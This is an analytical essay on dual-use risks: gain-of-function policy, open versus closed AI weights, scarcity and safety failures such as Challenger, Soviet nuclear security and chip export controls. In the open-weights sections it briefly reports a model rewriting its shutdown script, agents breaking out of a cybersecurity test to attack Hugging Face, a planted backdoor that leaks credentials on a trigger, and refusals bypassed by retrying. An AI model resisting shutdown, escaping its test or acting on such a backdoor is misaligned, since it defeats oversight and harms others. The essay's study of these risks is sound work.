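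People also disagreed about how much skill the work needed. WHO's advisers on smallpox research concluded that it had not taken exceptional knowledge, money or time. But Evans had studied poxviruses for decades, and a newcomer might fail at steps he finds routine. The paper would matter most to someone skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to do the work without it, such as a trained virologist who had never worked with poxviruses.

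Unlike most new pathogens, smallpox already has a good vaccine, and governments hold large stocks of it. But most countries had stopped routine vaccination by about 1980, so most people alive today have no protection. After an outbreak began, the vaccine would still have to reach them, and the paper did little to speed up that delivery.

### Restricting the experiment instead of the paper

Both disputes began too late, when the viruses already existed and the scientists wanted credit for them. American policy has since focused on the experiments. "Gain-of-function research" is work that makes a pathogen cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. The government paused some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014 and adopted a framework for reviewing it in 2017, according to Reason (2025).

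On 5 May 2025, one day before a broader policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the broader policy. In June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it was terminating or suspending such work. The replacement for the broader policy was more than ten months late.

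The U.S. government finally set out its policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal agencies from funding research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a re-created extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Its definition of harm explicitly includes information hazards. An independent body must first review any project that might fall under the ban, normally within 90 days.

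In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against gain-of-function (GOF) research, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson interprets the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy probably would not have stopped the horsepox project, which a private company funded in Canada. It also permits purely computational work, such as designing a new pathogen, unless a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern is involved. A finished design could be an information hazard even if nobody built it. As for publication, the U.S. Government only suggests that journals consider stricter review.

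The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban covers too much and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that some scientists who want tighter rules also fear the wording is too vague. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous.

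Vague wording matters because scientists must first judge their own projects. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory can lose its federal funding for up to five years for failing to recognise or report the result. This encourages scientists to report, but because reporting ends the experiment, they also have a reason to decide that nothing dangerous has happened. Each year, the reviewers may check up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless, which should make dangerous results harder to dismiss.

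Much of the system was still not in place in mid-November 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, research that NIH had identified as potentially dangerous was still paused until the agency set its own requirements. NIH had also drafted laboratory safety rules, which its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend from genetic engineering to all biological hazards.

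Another new rule restricts materials. According to Harvard Medical School, from July 2027 federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, and from October 2027 the same will apply to machines that make DNA in the laboratory. The rule does not bind private buyers, but it could still affect them if suppliers who want the researchers' business screen all their customers. It could then hinder someone who has already read the horsepox paper, which restricting publication can no longer do.

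## Are openly shared AI models more dangerous than closed ones?

Publishing an AI model's weights gives people something that can do much of the work for them, whereas readers of a published recipe for a virus must still do the laboratory work themselves. Developers can also share many other things, with different effects, which Bostrom (2016) compared in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

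He was mainly concerned with future systems at or above human level, which raise two problems. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

| What the developer shares | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Outsiders can improve the work, and it is harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits. | Rivals catch up, so the leader has less room to pause. |
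| Data | Much the same as for code. | Much the same as for code, and the data may expose private information. |
| Safety techniques and known risks | Every developer can use them. | They may give away how the system works. |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare. | Rivals who learn that they are close may race harder. |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals can see whether they would share in the benefits, which builds trust. | Bostrom raised no serious objection. |

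Bostrom worried most about sharing science and code. If all developers can use the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to build and test controls that nobody could design until the system existed. With a year's lead, it can pause to do this. If its rivals are only a month behind, one that skips this step may overtake it during the pause, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one will skip it. The leader would face the same choice if the controls made its system a hundred times slower.

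Sharing safety techniques helps rivals be careful but does little to help them catch up. Openness about goals can reduce enmity if it shows developers that they would benefit from a rival's success.

Bostrom also gave reasons why sharing science and code might make AI safer. A developer can easily test whether its system performs well but can fool itself about the system's safety, so outsiders may contribute more to safety than to performance. A lasting commitment to share would also give every developer a stake in the winner's success. Gan found that immediate publication can remove the contest between laboratories, but this result depends on a similar commitment.

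A developer could share its code early, when the information will spread anyway before the technology becomes dangerous, and stop later. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals have no assurance that they will benefit from the most advanced systems.

Some evidence suggests that sharing helps rivals catch up. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's open-weight Llama model. Llama may have helped mainly at the start, because leading Chinese developers soon trained competitive models of their own.

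### What changes when anyone can download a model?

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the model's weights. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

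Losing these safeguards can make accidents as well as misuse more likely. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script for shutting it down. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model did so in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Anyone who downloads the model has to supply their own guardrails.

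Downloadable weights also have advantages. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, which AISI's scientists need to do for some of their safety research. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' data to another company or worrying that the developer will change or withdraw the model.

Inspecting weights is much harder than reading ordinary software, however, because researchers can interpret only a small part of what billions of parameters do together. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. When a particular trigger appeared, the altered model handed over a software project's login credentials. The researchers warned that almost no security tool in use would detect this.

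Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the developer's version is safe.

### How much danger does an open model add?

Attackers already have search engines, older software and closed models, so an open model is not responsible for everything they do with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the extra harm they allow beyond what existing technology already allows. In symbols,

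$$\Delta=R_{\text{release}}-R_{\text{no release}}$$

where each $R$ is the expected harm from all available tools. If ten groups could carry out an attack without the open model and thirteen could do so with it, the release has added three capable groups.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the test in six steps. An analyst specifies who might do what with the model, works out how great that risk is without open models, and identifies the defences that already exist. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much risk the release adds, assesses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's test for publishing discoveries, this one takes account of defence as well as attack.

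Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier research and found that people who disagreed about misuse had often examined different steps and made different assumptions. They judged that the research was not enough to establish how much open models added to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This did not mean that the added risk was zero, and the judgement was based on the evidence available in early 2024, when models were much weaker.

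The test can mislead when each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If there are 10 capable attackers and ten releases in a row each increase that number by 10 per cent, no single release looks alarming, but the total rises to about 26. Analysts can avoid this by also comparing the latest model with what was available at a fixed earlier date, or by asking what would happen if every developer followed the same release rule.

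An open model adds more danger if the public can't already buy access to an equally capable closed one. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited some of their most capable hacking models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected users. This lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, an official at AISI, warned in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems.

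### How far behind are open models?

Researchers measure the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests of ability, and has a separate index for cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models* gives the results over time.

| Who measured it, and when | Ability | Lag |
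|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range for July comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated computer network that required a 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so neither result shows how often the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

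These figures do not clearly show whether the gap in hacking ability is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later estimate uses different tests and is near the top of AISI's range. AISI also cautioned that open models might not repeat the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

A later test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supports that caution. British and American government evaluators found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

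Open models may lag further behind closed ones in general ability than they appear to. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may be because the private testers often ran open models through outside companies, which may have run them badly.

A lag of a few months between closed and open models is useful only if defenders act during it. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every three months after a powerful closed model appears. About 20 per cent of the weaknesses would remain if an open model caught up after seven months, and about 40 per cent if it caught up after four.

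Attackers also care about cost. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could try about 45 times as many of these tasks with the open model.

Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, while the most capable systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain closed. American companies publish some weaker open models, but the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that they do so too irregularly for other businesses to plan around them. If only the United States banned open release, the Chinese models would still be available.

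### What have people done with them?

Downloadable models have already caused harm. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were making sexual images of children by running these models on their own computers. No company could see or block the requests. This case is good evidence of marginal risk, because the models gave offenders something that a closely monitored service would have tried to deny them.

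The evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons is much thinner. Most of it shows what models can do in tests rather than what criminals have done with them. Public records of attacks would also be a poor basis for comparing open and closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude, its closed model, against about thirty organisations. Anthropic discovered this by monitoring its service and banned the accounts. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, points out that a developer can't monitor an open model on somebody else's hardware. Closed models could therefore have more recorded misuse even if criminals used open ones more often.

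Epoch AI demonstrated a more specific danger in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

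Openness about software flaws usually favours defenders, but the Firefox experiment suggests that cheap AI can give attackers the advantage while users wait for an update. Firefox's makers could shorten that wait or delay publishing the corrected code. The experiment does not show that the work required open weights, since a closed model might have done it if its safeguards had failed.

Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. The most serious danger in this case came from a closed developer's accident. The American company Cisco has also released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code.

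Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, thinks this is overstated. He says a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Both may be right, but about different defenders. A technology company has engineers who can put a new model to work immediately, while many hospitals depend on suppliers and old equipment.

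### Misuse and concentrated control

Supporters of open release worry about what both the owner and the users of a closed model could do. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter from more than 200 organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them gives a few companies control over critical technology.

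Many signatories have a commercial interest in this position, since free models increase demand for chips and computing services. Closed developers also have an interest in restrictions on their competitors. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns that limits on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security.

Critics reply that open release gives dangerous abilities to people nobody can watch or stop. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes governments from Brussels to Beijing for promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. Both sides can be right, because releasing a model openly can keep its owner from gaining too much power while also helping criminals.

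Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so the developer can't take them away from a terrorist, but it also can't take them away from a newspaper or a foreign government that it dislikes.

Open weights provide only limited protection against concentrated control. A company can publish last year's model and keep its lead by holding back a stronger one. Anyone without the chips to run a large open model must rent computing power from someone else. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who replace American closed models with Chinese open ones may exchange one dependency for another.

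Openness about research can even help a small group gain control. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model in which a developer needs several key ideas to build advanced AI. If a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given idea in time, ten researchers working together have a 65 per cent chance, because $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$. If each side must find three ideas by itself, the team is about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed. If others publish the first two ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one.

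Sharing ideas helps small groups if a final insight matters most. If computing power matters more, sharing favours whoever owns the most chips, usually governments and large companies. Bostrom did not know which was more likely.

### Deciding model by model

Developers can decide how openly to share each model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how safe a model has proved to be. For example, a developer could let selected researchers examine a model's weights before deciding whether to publish them. This would allow some outside inspection without an irreversible release.

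On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that makes open release a separate decision from offering a model online. ChinaTechNews reports that the company will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. This comparison is close to a marginal-risk test and has the same weakness if the baseline keeps rising.

DeepSeek may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless its analysis finds a margin of safety, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. The dangerous areas are cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek documents the margin internally, so outsiders may be unable to check it. Safety disclosure has been rare in the industry. Of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released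 by October, only 3.6 per cent had published safety results.

Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced hacking ability. This safeguard may last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills. But someone with enough data and computing power could try, and removing those skills also makes the model less useful to defenders.

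The Manhattan Institute suggests exempting American laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Independent evaluation would address the main weakness of DeepSeek's policy, but the requirement would not bind developers in other countries. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public only until someone else releases an equally capable one.

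## Does scarcity make institutions take more risk?

Shortages of materials or equipment protect people by keeping dangerous tools out of most hands. Someone who downloads an open AI model still needs chips to run it, just as a government that had read the Smyth Report in 1945 still needed uranium to build a bomb. But a shortage of money or time can lead people who already have a dangerous technology to handle it less carefully.

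### The launch of Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The evening before the launch, Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). Its managers then reversed this advice, although its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

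The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. NASA had put itself under pressure by promising cheap, routine spaceflight, which required many flights a year. Nine missions in 1985 strained NASA's staff and equipment, yet the agency scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990.

The space shuttle program was short of money. According to the Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident, shuttle managers needed $285.3 million for spare parts and other supplies, and budget cuts took away $83.3 million. Postponing one set of purchases saved $11.2 million in 1986 but would have cost $32.8 million over the next two years. Technicians took 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed from other shuttles, and each removal risked damaging something. Some staff worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious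 loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle's planned launch.

The crowded schedule was more closely connected to the leak in Challenger's booster than the missing spares or the tired technicians, neither of which caused it. NASA held its formal review of Challenger's readiness while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring.

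### How damage came to seem normal

NASA had known about O-ring erosion for years, so a single late inspection report would probably not have stopped the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why NASA kept flying the shuttle despite the erosion. The design allowed none, but some appeared on the second shuttle flight. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seal could survive more, and accepted it. This decision became a precedent for the next one. When flights with little or no damage followed flights with more, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Once erosion became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

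*Changing NASA* (Vaughan, 2006) traces NASA's risk-taking partly to the agency's history of "competition and scarcity". The White House and Congress gave NASA too few resources for its ambitions, and the agency gradually came to put production ahead of technical caution. NASA still stopped flights when it found an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay them to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

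More money might not have prevented the Challenger accident. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of Vaughan's book, emphasises two causes other than the schedule: knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation, and people explained away test results they did not want. Both problems could also occur in a well-funded agency.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recounts that foam had hit the shuttle on every mission and that managers refused engineers' requests for satellite images of the damage. The official investigation concluded that the organisational causes of the first accident had persisted. Vaughan had joined the investigators' staff and written one of the report's chapters, so this conclusion is weaker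 support for her explanation than an independent finding would be. But she had also predicted another accident in her 1996 book, before she had any influence on the investigators.

NASA's shortage depended on its targets as well as its budget. The same staff and spare parts might have been enough for six flights a year. An institution can make itself short of time by promising too much, even if nobody cuts its funding.

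### Airlines, factories and mines

Accidents at ordinary companies are common enough for economists to measure how a company's finances affect them. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin, the share of its revenue left after operating costs, was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7.4 per cent lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

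The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good managers were simply better at both. The link was strongest among small airlines, where a margin ten points higher went with roughly 18 to 24 per cent fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely. But accidents were too rare for Rose to be sure that the groups really differed.

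However, according to BYU, a later study of 133 American airlines by Peter Madsen, who works at the university, found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline exceeded or missed its profit goal. An airline slightly short of its goal may be tempted to reach it by saving on maintenance, while one far short has less to gain from small savings. NASA's managers were like the airline slightly short of its goal, since each delayed launch put their target a little further out of reach.

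Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from many American industries between 2002 and 2009. A typical increase in a company's debt (one standard deviation) was followed the next year by 5.6 per cent more injuries at its workplaces, and 6.5 per cent more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

Companies with a lot of debt may differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due. Changes in the oil price also affected the cash available to non-oil factories owned by oil producers. In all three cases, injuries moved in the opposite direction to cash. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation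 increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent.

The agreement among three unrelated events is fairly persuasive, although none of the comparisons is perfect. Companies with loans falling due already had a different trend in injuries before the crisis, and the oil comparison covered only 19 affected companies. An earlier study found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations, but it was small and counted violations instead of injuries.

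Evidence from mining seems to point the other way. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that when the world price of a metal rose by 1 per cent, American mines producing it had 0.15 per cent more injuries per full-time worker. A 20 per cent price rise would therefore mean about 3 per cent more injuries, while the mines were earning more. Inspectors also found more violations of safety rules when prices rose.

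Charles and his colleagues explain this by two effects of a high metal price. It gives a mine more cash for equipment, but it also makes each hour of safety training more expensive, because the miners could have spent that hour digging valuable ore. They tested this on mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, the parent had more cash to share, but an hour of training at the first mine cost no more than before, and injuries there fell.

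A developer with ample funds can still be short of time, and may be under more time pressure than a poorer one. When it is doing well, each week of delay costs it more, so it may cut its testing short.

### Unpaid scientists and badly guarded uranium

The Soviet Union left nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up in December 1991, along with hundreds of tonnes of uranium and plutonium suitable for making more. Soviet officials had protected this material mainly by closing cities and borders and watching the staff. They had not kept accurate inventories, since a thief would have had nowhere to sell the material. Within a few months the borders were open, the police were weaker and inflation had destroyed the value of wages.

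In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. He wanted to sell it to buy a refrigerator and a stove. The plant's accounts allowed for the loss of about 3 per cent of its material during processing, and he kept his thefts within that allowance. Police caught him by accident when they arrested acquaintances of his for stealing batteries. The next year, thieves took uranium fuel from a naval yard near Murmansk, and the Russian officer who investigated said that potatoes were guarded better than the fuel.

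Senior staff were desperate too. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, who directed one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, shot himself after months of being unable to pay his employees.

Two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, had foreseen some of this and sponsored a 1991 law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for secure railway wagons and storage, and for contractors to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. By 2013 it had helped deactivate about 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. It also paid to dismantle the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that had replaced the one at Sverdlovsk. Related American programmes gave nuclear plants better fences, radiation detectors at the gates and proper inventories, which would have made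 Smirnov's method much harder.

In 1994, with Kazakhstan's agreement, an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected factory there to Oak Ridge. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their Soviet warheads to Russia. Nunn-Lugar money made this easier, but diplomacy and promises about the three countries' security also mattered.

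The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow to give weapons scientists another source of income by paying them to do civilian research. VECTOR, the former biological weapons laboratory in Siberia, received some of its grants. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) tested whether such payments helped by surveying 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. However, those grants did not go to scientists at random, and scientists who would consider such a job might not take it.

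No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough stolen material for a bomb. It is hard to say how much credit Nunn-Lugar deserves, because most would-be thieves may never have found a buyer. The record of thefts is also incomplete. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, has pointed out that nearly all the stolen bomb material police recovered came from places that had not noticed it was missing.

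Critics in the American Congress complained that the programme let Russia spend its own money on new weapons. That may have happened, but the Russian government of the 1990s was as likely to leave its guards unpaid. Poverty also made the government willing to let Americans into some of its most secret sites. Russia ended most of this cooperation between 2012 and 2014, when it had more money and its relations with the United States had worsened.

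### Why scarce uranium is reassuring

Smirnov's uranium was worth stealing because it was scarce, but scarcity also kept thieves from getting enough for a bomb. The 1.5 kilograms he stole was far too little.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, considers this good luck. In *Differential Technology Development*, he notes that governments failed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret but did restrict the materials, processes and key components. He compares this with other attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rule. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to develop the technology and can do so cheaply in small places.

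Nuclear weapons are expensive for reasons other than the energy they release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only around $50,000. An ordinary person might have been able to afford a different way of releasing the same energy.

Bostrom explored that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the paper that Nielsen discusses. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not restrict the ingredients without abolishing much of ordinary life. They could not rely on deterrence either, because some people would use the weapon even if it killed them.

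Suppose one adult in ten million would do so. If only 50,000 people had the means, there would be about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of them was willing. If five billion people had the means, about 500 would be willing, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss five.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless institutions change. He describes the present arrangement, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", by three features:

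- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that almost everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
- People and governments have varied motives. Many act largely in their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

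Under the hypothesis, the danger depends on institutions as much as on inventions. The same discovery would be survivable in a world that could detect and stop every attempt to use it, so Bostrom considers much more intensive surveillance and stronger global government as possible remedies. He recognises that both could be abused. Of the four dangers, they would reduce misuse but greatly increase the risk from concentrated power.

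AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025) accepts that scarce materials once limited what malicious people could do and that this protection is weakening. But it argues that mass surveillance has failed to prevent terrorist attacks, including those in Boston and Paris, and that states built around control adapt badly to new threats. It recommends early warning systems, spare capacity in critical infrastructure and citizens who can make informed judgements for themselves.

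This is a good objection to surveillance as a general policy. It is less convincing in the case of easy nukes, because an explosion destroys a city before people can adapt. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether the next cheap weapon resembles a pathogen, which spreads slowly enough for people to respond, or a bomb. Nobody knows whether any cheap technology of the bomb kind exists. Nielsen calls the hypothesis an open question and contrasts it with a "Friendly World", in which such a discovery is extremely unlikely even under present institutions.

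### Are advanced chips like uranium?

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips that developers use to train advanced AI models, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Chips also can't be copied over the internet, so they fit Sandberg's conditions for a successful restriction much better than software does. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the export of encryption programs and failed, because anyone could copy the code.

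In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. There is some evidence that this hindered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's difficulty was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. But the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies also produced most of the open models that trailed the best closed ones by only a few months in 2026. Those models might have matched the closed ones without the controls, so the short gap does not prove that the controls had no effect.

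The protection from chip controls is also temporary, because the computing needed to train a given AI model falls as developers find better methods, while the uranium needed for a given bomb is nearly fixed by physics. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 100,000 chips would need only about 1,600 of the same chips four years later. Chip controls can therefore delay access to a particular ability, but they can't withhold it for decades as uranium controls have. They also do little to stop someone from running a model that another developer has released.

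A delay is useful if somebody uses it to make AI safer. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a larger advantage can take more precautions. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, gave a different reason for the controls, saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A leader with that aim may use the extra time to get further ahead instead of making AI safer.

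The controls have made the rivalry more bitter. China put more money into its own chip industry and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and other materials that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Each government now has more reason to think that the other wants to cripple it, which means higher enmity in the race models. Some of this would have happened anyway, since China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before 2022.

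An earlier embargo ended much worse, in a war between Japan and the United States. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped the shipments after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before the reserves ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering. The embargo was not the only cause, since Japan was already fighting a war of conquest in China, but it limited how long Japan's leaders could wait to act.

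A chip shortage creates less urgency than an oil shortage, because computers keep working after the supplier stops selling replacements, while oil is used up when it is burned. The pressure would be greater if leaders came to believe that a few months' lead in AI would decide everything. It would then be especially dangerous that most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

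### Would abundance end the competition?

Enough wealth for everybody might make rivals less dangerous. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin made a version of this argument in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971). He thought that classes and states had long used material want to justify their domination, and that modern technology could end that want. But he thought people would be free only if society also replaced its hierarchies with small, self-governing communities, so his argument is partly about institutions.

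Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that advanced AI could increase wealth so much that rivals would have far more to gain by sharing it than by fighting over it. His reasoning depends on the fact that each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Suppose that two equal rivals value wealth by its logarithm and that total wealth is about to grow by a factor of $g$. Either can accept half, or try to seize everything at the risk of losing all the growth and ending up where it started. It will accept a chance of failure of up to

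$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 2g}$$

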